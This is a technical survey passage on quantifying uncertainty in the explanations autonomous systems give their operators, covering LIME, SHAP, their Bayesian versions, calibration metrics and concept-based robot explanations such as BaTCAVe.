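# Measuring the uncertainty of an autonomous system's explanations for its human operators

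## What can be uncertain when a machine explains its action

Autonomous systems such as delivery robots, self-driving cars and software agents choose their own actions, which a human supervisor, the operator, can approve, stop or override. Many also give the operator a reason for what they did, such as a highlighted region of a camera image, a short label or a sentence. The system computes this reason, and it can be wrong even when the action was right. Research on uncertain explanations therefore tries to attach a confidence figure or a range to the reason itself. Most of this research uses one-off prediction tasks, in which a model classifies an image or a loan application and its answer has no effect on the next input. A robot works in a closed loop, where each action changes what it observes next.

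When a delivery robot stops on a pavement and shows the message "vehicle ahead", its operator can ask whether there is a vehicle, whether the robot was right to stop, and whether detecting a vehicle caused the stop. The camera feed may show whether a vehicle is there. Whether the robot was right to stop also depends on what would have happened if it had kept going. Stopping may be wrong if the vehicle is a van safely parked across the road, and it may be right even with no vehicle there, if a child is in the way. The camera feed cannot show what caused the stop, because the cause lies in the robot's internal workings.

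Decision uncertainty is doubt about which action is right or how the chosen action will turn out. Explanation uncertainty is doubt about whether the stated reason produced the action. If a display shows "vehicle ahead, 80%", the operator cannot tell from the number whether it refers to the decision, the explanation, or the detection of the vehicle.

### Right actions with false reasons, and the reverse

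Both mismatches have occurred on a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) tested CW-Net, a method that translates the workings of a car's planning software into concepts people can read. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) gives "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist" as examples. In one episode, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed the cone was the problem. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped, according to *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), written by a co-author of the study who works for Motional, the car's developer. The display attributed the stop to a stopped vehicle ahead, which was the software's actual reason for stopping, even though no such vehicle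 existed and the car was wrong to stop.

The other episode involved a cyclist. The car was right to stop, and anyone watching would have assumed that the planning software had reacted to the cyclist. The CW-Net display indicated otherwise, and the safety driver became more cautious. Later analysis traced the braking to a separate backup system. The false reason was only an onlooker's assumption and never appeared on the screen. The delivery robot, however, could display a false reason for a correct stop if a bumper sensor halted it in front of a child while the planner's message still read "vehicle ahead". The operator would have no reason to object to the stop, but could be badly wrong about what the robot will do when the next child is out of the sensor's range.

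Tomov describes CW-Net's explanations as causally faithful because the planner acts only on the displayed concepts. The cyclist episode shows that this faithfulness covers only the planner. Other components can also apply the brakes, so an explanation can be faithful to the planner and still omit what stopped the car.

A faithful reason is most useful when the action is wrong. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) discusses an experiment in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35-mph speed sign, and a Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. A person on board might not notice the sticker or understand why the car accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would have let that person intervene.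 The McAfee researchers did not test such a message on drivers.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what caused the system's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes the model used that reason to make the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst outcome in that setting. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that even a true statement about the world can be an unfaithful explanation if the model reached the same conclusion in another way. For example, the robot may cite a vehicle that is in front of it when a low battery made it stop. Asking people whether a reason sounds right does not detect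 unfaithfulness. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) stresses systematic intervention over subjective assessment, and removing the traffic cone was an intervention of this kind.

### Forms of explanation

A feature attribution scores each input's contribution to the output. For the delivery robot, it might assign +0.5 to the laser scanner, +0.3 to one patch of the camera image and −0.1 to the map. A concept explanation replaces raw inputs with a small set of concepts that people understand, such as "vehicle ahead" or "close to cyclist", usually with a score for each. An explanation in sentences is the easiest to read, but how it relates to the action depends entirely on how it was produced. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a text generator that is trained on human-written explanations and runs alongside the model. Training rewards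 plausible text, but nothing in this setup guarantees that the text is faithful to how the model reached its output.

Any of these forms can be built into the system or post-hoc, meaning a separate method computes the explanation for a system that was not designed to explain itself. Atakishiyev and colleagues list both kinds for self-driving cars, and warn that language models can produce explanations that sound authoritative but are incorrect.

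### How LIME and SHAP work

The two best-known post-hoc methods both fit a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME divides the input into recognisable components, such as image patches. It then greys out a random selection of patches in each of many copies and runs the model on every copy. For the robot, f(z) would be the model's score for "stop" on the altered image z. LIME gives copies closer to the original x more weight, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. The surrogate g is a weighted sum over the visible patches. LIME chooses the coefficients of g to minimise the sum of π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² over all copies, with a cap on how many can be non-zero. These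 coefficients are the explanation. A large positive coefficient on the patch with the van means that, for images like this one, hiding the van lowers the score for stopping.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If features are added to an empty input one at a time, the amount by which each changes the output depends on the order in which they are added. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear fit of LIME's type yields exactly these averages if a copy with k of the M features present has the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With four features, a copy that keeps one or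 three of them has weight 1/4, and a copy that keeps two has weight 1/8. The weight is infinite when no feature or every feature is present, which forces the surrogate to match the model at those two points. The attributions therefore add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its baseline output. An exact calculation needs 2 to the power M combinations, so the practical version, KernelSHAP, uses a sample of them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, write LIME and KernelSHAP as one least-squares equation in which the main difference is the choice of weights.

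The credit that an explanation assigns to each input depends on choices that the operator rarely sees. Suppose a robot stops only if its camera and its laser scanner both detect something, so that the output is the product of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. If the baseline is that neither sensor detects anything, each gets half the credit for the stop. If the baseline is that the camera already detects something, the laser scanner gets all of it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use this product to show that two attributions can disagree without either being wrong, because they are based on different comparisons. They also cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four prediction tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They caution that most attributions describe associations,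 and are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

LIME's explanations can also vary by chance, because it draws its altered copies at random. Two runs on the same image can rank the patches differently, a problem that Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP address. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in the explanation.

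Attributions can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Even if the classifier's answer was right and the explanation was faithful, relying on those words would fail on text from other sources.

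That task involved one-off predictions, and a closed loop adds two difficulties. First, an attribution covers only one output for one input. If the robot faces the van only because it turned left ten seconds earlier, an attribution over the current image cannot show that. Second, the method needs many runs of the model for each explanation. In 2016, LIME took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. Computers are now much faster, but a moving robot receives new images many times a second.

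### Kinds of doubt

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, such as whether the driver of a parked van will pull out in the next two seconds, and more training data would not remove it. More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge, for example about a type of vehicle missing from a robot's training set. The boundary between the two depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that researchers treat as irreducible within a chosen modelling framework. If engineers gave the robot a microphone that picks up a running engine, it could learn to predict part of what had counted as chance.

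Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more data of the same kind can fail to reduce epistemic uncertainty. In Young's construction, a hidden coin flip determines the answer in one region of the input space, but every training example comes from another region, where the coin has no influence. The uncertainty stays at one bit however many of these examples are added, but a single observation from the first region removes it. Similarly, the robot may learn nothing about braking on ice from a million more drives on dry pavement.

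Doubt about the explanation of a past action is almost entirely epistemic. When a robot has stopped, something caused it to stop, and the doubt is about what that cause was. In principle, further tests on the system should be able to reduce this doubt, even where the robot faced real chance when it decided.

A credible interval is one way to express such doubt. It is a range that contains the unknown quantity with a stated probability, given the assumed statistical model and the data. Suppose the image patch with the van has an importance of 0.40, with a 95% credible interval from 0.30 to 0.50. Under the method's assumptions, 95% is the probability that this importance, a coefficient of the surrogate, lies in that range. An operator would probably misread it as the probability that the van caused the stop.

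### Calibration, worked by hand

A single confidence figure, such as "80% sure that this was the reason", needs a different check, called calibration, which compares stated confidence with how often the statements prove correct. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives a simple example in which ten answers each carry a confidence of 0.7 and seven are correct, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated for that set. Calibration is a property of a series of statements, because a single explanation is either correct or incorrect, and no confidence strictly between 0 and 1 can match that outcome exactly.

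Suppose the delivery robot makes ten stops and gives a reason with a confidence figure each time. Engineers then establish which reasons were the true causes, though whether they could do so in practice is disputed. Six of the ten reasons prove correct.

| Stated confidence | Explanations | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

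Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy across groups of similar confidence, weighted by group size. Here it is 5/10 × 0.1 + 5/10 × 0.1 = 0.1. The robot is overconfident by ten percentage points in both groups.

Replacing all ten figures with 0.6, the average accuracy, puts them in one group whose confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE falls to zero, a perfect score. But the new figures no longer help the operator tell a true reason from a false one.

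AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct reasons from incorrect ones. It is the chance that a random correct reason gets higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counted as half, so a value of 0.5 means no signal. Six correct and four incorrect reasons form 24 pairs. With the original figures, the correct reason has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the incorrect reason in 2, and the other 10 are ties. The AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. With the constant figure, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. An operator using the original figures could investigate only the reasons with a confidence of 0.5 and catch three of the four incorrect ones. With the constant figure, the operator would have to investigate all ten or pick at random.

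This weakness matters most for accurate systems. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. A robot whose reasons are correct 99% of the time could get a low ECE by displaying "99%" with every explanation.

ECE also depends on the grouping, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. If three of the five low-confidence reasons had been correct instead of two, the robot would be overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. The ECE would still be 0.1 with two groups, but if they were merged, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.7 and the ECE would be 0. ECE can also jump sharply when predictions change only slightly. *Calibration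 through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows this with a perfectly calibrated predictor that answers 1/2 in two cases, and whose two predictions then move slightly apart. Ten stops are also far too few to judge the robot's calibration, because an accuracy of 0.8 from five cases has a standard error of about 0.18, which is larger than the gap in the table.

### Trust, reliance and the points in dispute

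A well-calibrated figure that also separates true reasons from false ones may still fail to change what an operator does. Trust is an operator's attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the operator does, such as letting the robot wait or ordering it to drive on. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, treat trust as a psychological state and regard behaviour as the more objective evidence, partly because people who report different levels of trust may act alike. They cite a study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback on a system's performance tended to raise self-reported trust without a matching change in behaviour. They call over-reliance misuse and under-use disuse. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting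 it when it is wrong. A display that makes every operator feel more trusting could lead them to rely on the robot more even when it is wrong.

Some researchers treat an explanation as an estimate and ask for an error range around it, while others hold that operators chiefly need the system's confidence in its decision. Seuss (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification to Enhance Trustability*, wants to merge the two lines of research so that a system returns an explanation together with the uncertainty of the decision and the source of that uncertainty. A more radical proposal is to build the system so that its decision has to depend on the stated reason. Sceptics would show operators less, or something else altogether. The choice among these views depends on three disputed questions. The first is whether anyone can check a confidence figure for an explanation,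 given that a model's decision process is not directly observable and researchers judge faithfulness through proxies, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains. The second is whether confidence in the explanation follows the uncertainty of the decision, or can be high even when the decision is uncertain. The third is whether operators who see such figures rely on the system more appropriately than those who do not.

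## The view that an explanation is an estimate and needs an error range

Most explanation methods estimate something from a sample. LIME draws altered copies of an input, KernelSHAP samples combinations of features, and concept methods learn each concept from a set of example images. Another sample would give a different result, as in an opinion poll. Pollsters publish a margin of error for this reason, and supporters of this view argue that explanations need one too. If a delivery robot's display gives the van in the road an importance of 0.40 and the shadow beside it 0.35, the operator should know whether a second run could reverse the order.

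If two runs of the same method on the same image and model disagree, at least one has missed the quantity the method is meant to estimate, and an operator who sees only one run cannot notice the disagreement. This argument does not depend on any theory of what makes an explanation true. *φ-Table* (2025), which proposes a summary of SHAP results with standard errors and confidence intervals, lists several sources of such variation, including the altered copies, the background samples that serve as a baseline, any auxiliary model, the fitted predictor and the choice of cases to explain.

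### One hundred runs of LIME

Runs differ more for some models and cases than for others. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* describes a test in which researchers generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six regions. In each region, only three of the features determined the correct label. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and ran LIME 100 times on one data point from each region. LIME selected three features each time, but the selection varied between runs. It also tended to select the features that defined the regions, even where other features determined the label. When the researchers cut the sampling distance to a tenth of its original value for one of the points, LIME selected the correct three features.

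The study names three sources of uncertainty: randomness in the sampling, the choice of settings such as sample size and sampling distance, and variation between data points in how credible the explanation makes the model look. The third appeared with a text classifier that separated posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME selected the relevant words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in run after run, but for another it selected mostly uninformative words. An error range around a single explanation covers only the randomness in the sampling, not the choice of sampling distance, which someone has to make before the sampling starts.

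LIME's explanations are sometimes stable. The researchers also trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two high-risk defendants. The same five features, including race and age, came up consistently. An error range would still be useful here, because an operator who sees a single run cannot tell whether the explanation is stable.

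### How BayesLIME and BayesSHAP work

Running LIME 100 times for every explanation takes a lot of computation, so Slack and colleagues developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which estimate the variation from a single run. In one example, they used LIME to explain a prediction about a COMPAS defendant, first with 100 altered copies of the defendant's data and then with 2,000, and the two explanations contradicted each other. BayesLIME's intervals overlapped with 100 copies, so it was unclear which feature mattered most, but with 2,000 they were narrow enough to show that it was "Female".

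BayesLIME takes LIME's weighted fit and adds a statistical model of its errors. For each altered copy z, it assumes that the output of the complex model is

y = φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + ε

Here z₁ is 1 if the first image patch is visible and 0 if it is greyed out, φ₁ is the importance of that patch, and ε is the surrogate's error. The error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ²/π(z), where π(z) is LIME's weight for closeness to the original image. A close copy has a large weight and so a small error variance, which means the surrogate has to match it more closely than a distant copy.

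A Bayesian method also needs a prior, a distribution for the unknown quantities before any data arrive. Slack and colleagues give the importances a normal prior centred on zero with variance τ², so the importances are more certain when the surrogate's errors are smaller. They give τ² a scaled inverse chi-squared prior, a standard choice for an unknown variance, and make this prior so weak that the data outweigh it almost immediately.

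The priors and the data combine into a posterior distribution that has an exact formula, so the intervals add little to LIME's computing time. Let Z be a table with one row per copy and one column per patch, Π the diagonal matrix of weights, Y the list of outputs and I the identity matrix. Then

V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹ and φ̂ = VZᵀΠY

The importances have posterior mean φ̂ and, for a given τ², covariance τ²V. The estimate of τ² is close to s², which is the surrogate's average squared error, weighted by closeness, plus a small term for the size of the importances.

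As an example with a single patch, suppose the robot's explainer makes 100 copies, each with a weight of 0.5, and the patch with the van is visible in 50 of them. Then ZᵀΠZ is 50 × 0.5 = 25, and V is 1/26. If the average score for "stop" in those 50 copies is 0.42, the posterior mean is 25 × 0.42/26, or about 0.40, which is slightly closer to zero because of the prior. With τ² = 0.05, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.05/26, or about 0.044, which gives a 95% credible interval from about 0.32 to 0.49.

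BayesSHAP uses the same equations but replaces LIME's weights with KernelSHAP's. In both cases, the posterior mean equals the importance that the original method would compute from the same copies and weights. A display could therefore keep its existing numbers and add a range to each.

The model gives the operator a credible interval for each importance and a score for how well the surrogate fits the complex model near this case. The posterior distribution of ε is a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, and the score is the curve's height at zero. This height is a probability density, so it can exceed 1. It is about 1.8 for a weighted error of 0.05 and about 5.6 for an error of 0.005. An operator could use the score to compare two explanations but could not read it as a percentage.

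As the number of copies grows, the uncertainty of the importances falls to zero, but the error of the surrogate levels off at the amount a weighted sum cannot remove. The operator needs both outputs because the interval can be narrow even when the explanation is poor.

### How many copies an interval needs

LIME and KernelSHAP come with no guidance on how many copies to use. Slack and colleagues derive a formula for the number of additional copies, G, that a chosen interval requires:

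G = 4s² / (π̄ × (W/q)²) − S

S is the number of copies already used, s² is the weighted error measured on them, and π̄ is their average weight. W is the desired size of the interval, and q is the number of standard deviations for the chosen confidence level, which is 1.96 for 95%.

The formula follows from the variance of one patch's importance after N copies, which is about 4s²/(π̄N). The 4 appears because a patch that is visible half the time has a variance of 1/4. This variance is about twice that in the single-patch example, because a fit with many patches also has to separate each patch's effect from the others. Setting the standard deviation equal to W/q and solving for N gives the total number of copies, and subtracting S gives G.

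Suppose the weighted error is 0.05, the average weight is 0.5 and the explainer has already used 100 copies. At 95% confidence, the formula gives these results:

| W | Total copies | Additional copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 154 | 54 |
| 0.05 | 615 | 515 |
| 0.025 | 2,459 | 2,359 |

Each halving of W multiplies the total by four.

Slack and colleagues describe W as the width of the credible interval, but their formula sets W equal to q standard deviations, which is the distance from the centre of the interval to one end, or half the width. An engineer who wants an interval 0.10 wide from end to end therefore has to enter 0.05, and needs 515 additional copies instead of the 54 needed when entering 0.10.

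The formula assumes that the weighted error stays the same as copies accumulate. Slack and colleagues tested this on 100 images of the handwritten digit 4, starting from 200 copies each. The intervals came out about as wide as requested, which suggests that they measured the requested and observed widths the same way. The number of copies per image ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the loosest requirement and from 200 to 20,000 for stricter ones.

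These numbers are manageable for a loan application because the decision can wait. A robot that explained ten images a second, using 615 copies of each, would have to run its model more than 6,000 extra times a second. It could explain only the images for which it decides to stop or turn, but difficult images need more copies, so the operator would still receive some explanations much later than others.

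Slack and colleagues use focused sampling to reduce the number of times the complex model must be run. Their explainer draws a batch of candidate copies, calculates the uncertainty in the surrogate's prediction of the complex model's output for each, and mostly runs the complex model on the copies with the greatest uncertainty. On photographs of French bulldogs, the surrogate's fit stabilised within a couple of hundred runs, compared with more than 1,000 for random sampling.

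### Tests of the Bayesian versions

All the tests of BayesLIME and BayesSHAP use one-off predictions. To check the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 copies and counted how often they contained the importance computed from 10,000 copies. A 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time. Across 13 sets of cases, BayesLIME's rate was between 91.4% and 97.2%, and BayesSHAP's was between 87.9% and 98.4%. BayesSHAP fell below 90% in four of the 13, so its intervals there were somewhat too narrow. The results also depend on the weak priors. With the most extreme prior settings the researchers tried on the digit 4, BayesLIME's rate fell to 72% or rose to 100%. The intervals usually predict where the method's own answer will settle, but the comparison does not test whether the highlighted patches caused the output.

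Slack and colleagues also measured stability by comparing explanations of slightly different inputs and finding the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. The Bayesian versions were 53% more stable on average than LIME and SHAP, and the improvement was statistically significant in every comparison except BayesSHAP on German Credit, a set of loan applications. A likely cause is focused sampling, which the researchers used for the Bayesian versions in this test. The intervals cannot have produced the gain, because the posterior mean is the same as the original method's answer when both use the same copies.

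A study with 31 people tested whether the surrogate's fit score identifies good explanations. The researchers generated several explanations for each of 15 images of digits. They chose the best LIME explanation by its usual fit score and the best BayesLIME explanation by the height of the error curve at zero. They then hid the patches that each explanation ranked as most important and asked participants to name the digit. Participants misnamed the digit 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME's patches hidden and 25.7% with LIME's, so BayesLIME had selected more informative patches.

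This is weak evidence for showing error ranges to operators. The reported p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The participants were students and researchers with computer science backgrounds who were asked to recognise digits. They did not see an error range or decide whether to accept a model's answer. Even if hiding a patch makes a digit harder for people to recognise, that does not show that the classifier needed the patch.

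### Learning the explanation in advance

BayesLIME starts again for every new image, whereas *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) trains a separate model in advance to produce the explanations. The method first measures how much the original model's error increases when each input is hidden. Suppose hiding the van raises the robot's error from 0.2 to 0.8, and hiding the laser reading raises it from 0.2 to 0.4. The increases are 0.6 and 0.2, so the van gets 75% of the importance and the laser reading 25%. The explanation model learns to predict these shares from the input alone, so the correct answers are needed only for training.

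Schwab and Karlen calculate the error range with the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique that imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. They train many explanation models, each on a different random draw of the training data. They take the median of the models' answers as the importance and the range that holds, for example, the middle 95% of answers as the interval. This interval reflects how much the explanation depends on the data used to train the explainer, whereas BayesLIME's reflects how much it depends on the altered copies of a single input. Schwab and Karlen report that interval width correlated strongly with the accuracy of the importances on new data, mainly in image classification. CXPlain is also fast once trained, which matters more for a moving robot than for a loan application.

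### Choosing more informative copies

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, keep BayesLIME's statistical model but change how the explainer selects copies. Focused sampling looks for copies on which the surrogate is uncertain and ignores how close a candidate is to the original image. The new method, EAGLE, selects the copy with the largest value of

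π(z) × zᵀVz

The first factor is the closeness weight, and the second measures how uncertain the surrogate is about that copy. Suppose one copy has a weight of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.8, and another has a weight of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.3. Focused sampling favours the first, more distant copy, but EAGLE selects the second because its product is larger (0.27 against 0.08). Chugh and colleagues prove that this rule picks the copy with the greatest expected reduction in uncertainty about the importances.

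They ran each method repeatedly on the same inputs and compared the five most important features from each run. The measure is the number of features that two runs share divided by the number that appear in either run. Two runs that share four of their five features score 4/6, or 0.67. Averages for 50 inputs per dataset were:

| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
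| German Credit (loans) | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.775 |
| Adult Income (census) | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.822 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.785 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.825 |

BayesLIME was hardly more repeatable than LIME on the four tabular datasets, and slightly less repeatable on three of them. The 53% gain that Slack and colleagues report therefore does not extend to repeated runs on the same input. A method can also be repeatable without giving an error range. GLIME, which draws its copies from a small area around the input and provides no intervals, scored 0.920 for repeatability on ImageNet, higher than EAGLE.

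Chugh and colleagues also compared 90% credible intervals for one randomly selected case from German Credit and one from Adult Income. EAGLE's intervals were narrower for every feature than those of BayesLIME and BayLIME, another Bayesian version of LIME. Narrower intervals are an improvement only if they still contain the right value 90% of the time. Part of the narrowing can come from assumptions. In this model, the matrix V depends on which copies the explainer selects and on the strength of the prior, but not on the outputs for those copies. The researchers found that a stronger prior always reduced the measured uncertainty on tabular data, but the strongest prior made the rankings less consistent on three of the four datasets.

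EAGLE needed 310 to 390 runs of the complex model to reduce uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500. On COMPAS, a 500-run explanation took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.1 with LIME. Eight seconds is acceptable for an engineer reviewing a stop afterwards, but too long for an operator deciding whether to override it.

For text, Chugh and colleagues suggest a display that would also suit a camera image. In their spam filter example, the colour of each word shows its importance, and the thickness of its border shows the width of the interval. The operator can see which highlighted words have uncertain importance without reading any numbers.

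### What these intervals leave out

Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* that the intervals of BayesLIME and CXPlain cover only the explainer's estimation error. They illustrate this with a medical model that uses cholesterol and sodium intake. Two patients with similar values receive the same diagnosis, but cholesterol is the most important feature for one and sodium for the other. Each explanation may be a precise estimate for its patient. The explanations differ because the decision boundary, the line where the model's answer changes, winds sharply in that area. A robot could likewise give different explanations for two almost identical camera images taken a moment apart, even with a narrow interval around each explanation.

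Hill and colleagues' method, GPEC, widens the uncertainty in such areas. It collects explanations for many inputs and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function between known points, to predict the explanation for a new input. The influence of a known explanation depends on distances along the decision boundary. For two points on the boundary, the similarity is exp(−λd), where d is the length of the path between them along the boundary and λ is a setting. With λ = 1, a straight path of length 1 gives a similarity of 0.37. If the boundary winds and the path has length 3, the similarity drops to 0.05. Nearby explanations then provide little information, so the uncertainty grows. GPEC can also add the uncertainty from BayesLIME or CXPlain to its own.

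Other researchers ask how much an attribution would change if the model were different. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) separates claims about important features into robust and fragile ones, and compares its intervals with the variation in attributions when researchers retrain the model on bootstrap samples. This is useful to an engineer who wants to draw conclusions about the data. But a robot's operator wants to know why one particular model stopped the robot, and a retrained model might have stopped it for another reason.

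*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) addresses a feature's average importance over all cases. According to the paper, there was no existing method for constructing confidence intervals for this average. Such an interval could help a regulator decide whether a fleet of robots generally relies on its cameras, but it would not help an operator understand why a robot made a particular stop.

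### Concept scores for robots

In *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024) apply the idea of an error range to explanations of robots' decisions. They argue that highlighting parts of an image is not enough, because an engineer who sees a car highlighted still does not know whether its colour or its model influenced the robot. Their method, BaTCAVe, scores human concepts such as "dark" or "orange" and gives each score a spread. It explains networks that have already been trained, whereas CW-Net builds concepts into a vehicle's planner.

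BaTCAVe extends TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image classifiers. A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers called activations. To test the concept "dark", an engineer collects pictures of dark and light surfaces and trains a simple classifier to separate their activations. The direction from the light side to the dark side represents the concept. The TCAV score is the share of test images for which moving the activations slightly in that direction would increase the network's output. A score near 1 means the concept consistently raises the output, a score near 0 means it consistently lowers the output, and a score of 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

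A robot's output is often a set of continuous movements instead of a class such as "zebra". Sagar and colleagues therefore let the engineer define an action concept, a rule that selects the behaviour to explain. For a robot arm, the rule could be that the hand moves right and down while the gripper is open. The engineer also defines input concepts, such as "dark", that might explain this behaviour, and provides a set of examples for each.

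The uncertainty comes from the direction of the concept, because many dividing surfaces may separate dark from light almost equally well, each with its own direction. BaTCAVe starts with a normal prior over directions and uses the labelled examples to approximate a posterior. It then draws several directions from the posterior and takes a yes-or-no vote for every combination of direction and test image. Ten directions and 20 images give 200 votes, and if 168 are positive, the score is 0.84, with the standard deviation as the measure of spread.

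Before trusting a score, the engineer also checks how accurately the classifier separates the concept from its contrast on new examples. Sagar and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Case | Accuracy of the concept classifier | Spread | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-base | Low | Any | Do not trust the explanation; try other concepts |
| Imprecise | High | High | Use with caution, since several explanations are possible |
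| Precise | High | Low | Trust the explanation |

The user sets the thresholds. An engineer debugging a robot arm on an assembly line can be lenient, while an authority approving a self-driving car should be strict. An imprecise result may mean that the two concepts are too similar or that the test images lack variety, and the method cannot show which.

### The orange box

The clearest result comes from a JetBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. To train its network to avoid obstacles, Sagar and colleagues used 175 images of free space and 175 of obstacles. Every obstacle image showed an orange box. The network reached 100% accuracy on validation images. The researchers showed the training images to 20 engineering students with at least a year's experience of training neural networks and asked what the network had learned. Many expected it to recognise orange. BaTCAVe gave a higher score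 to "dark" than to "orange", which suggested that the network separated dark objects from light ones and treated the orange box as a dark object.

The researchers checked this by gradually changing the brightness of the box, and the network's confidence changed with it. This intervention is stronger evidence than the score alone. The finding also matters for safety, because a robot that avoids dark objects could drive into a pale one. When they retrained only the network's last layer instead of the whole network, "orange" became more prominent relative to "dark", as they had intended.

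The experiment supports concept explanations more than error ranges, because the surprising result was the score for "dark", and nobody tested whether the spread helped the students or anyone else. A higher score for "dark" also can't be compared directly with the score for "orange", because the researchers tested dark images against light ones but orange images against random colours. Sagar and colleagues acknowledge that BaTCAVe can only score concepts that an engineer thinks of testing.

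### Robot arms and a simulated car

Sagar and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had learned three tasks from demonstrations. The input concepts were the arm's sensor readings: information about the object, the position and orientation of the arm's hand, and the opening of its gripper. These are some of the scores, with their spreads:

| Task and movement | Object | Hand position | Hand orientation | Gripper |
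|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, upwards | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 0.04 | 0.42 ± 0.49 | 0.39 ± 0.48 |
| Pick and place, along the x-axis | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.54 ± 0.49 | 0.96 ± 0.16 | 0.09 ± 0.09 |
| Fit a nut, along the x-axis | 0.64 ± 0.47 | 0.59 ± 0.49 | 0.44 ± 0.49 | 0.87 ± 0.32 |

Lifting the cube depended clearly on the object and the position of the hand, while orientation and gripper had no consistent effect. In another version, where the arm received camera images and spoken-style commands such as "Lift the box", the scores for image concepts were highly uncertain. At the moment of lifting, the verb mattered more than the other language concepts.

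The closest example to continuous operation is a simulated car that learned to steer by trial and error. Sagar and colleagues calculated the score for "black shades" (the road) at each moment of a drive. The car pointed off the road at about step 35, and the score rose as it steered back at about step 41. The researchers interpret this rise as the car recovering by focusing on the road. A curve like this could show an operator how the reasons for steering change as the car's actions change its view, though each point, like a feature attribution, explains only a single moment.

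### What the spread of a concept score measures

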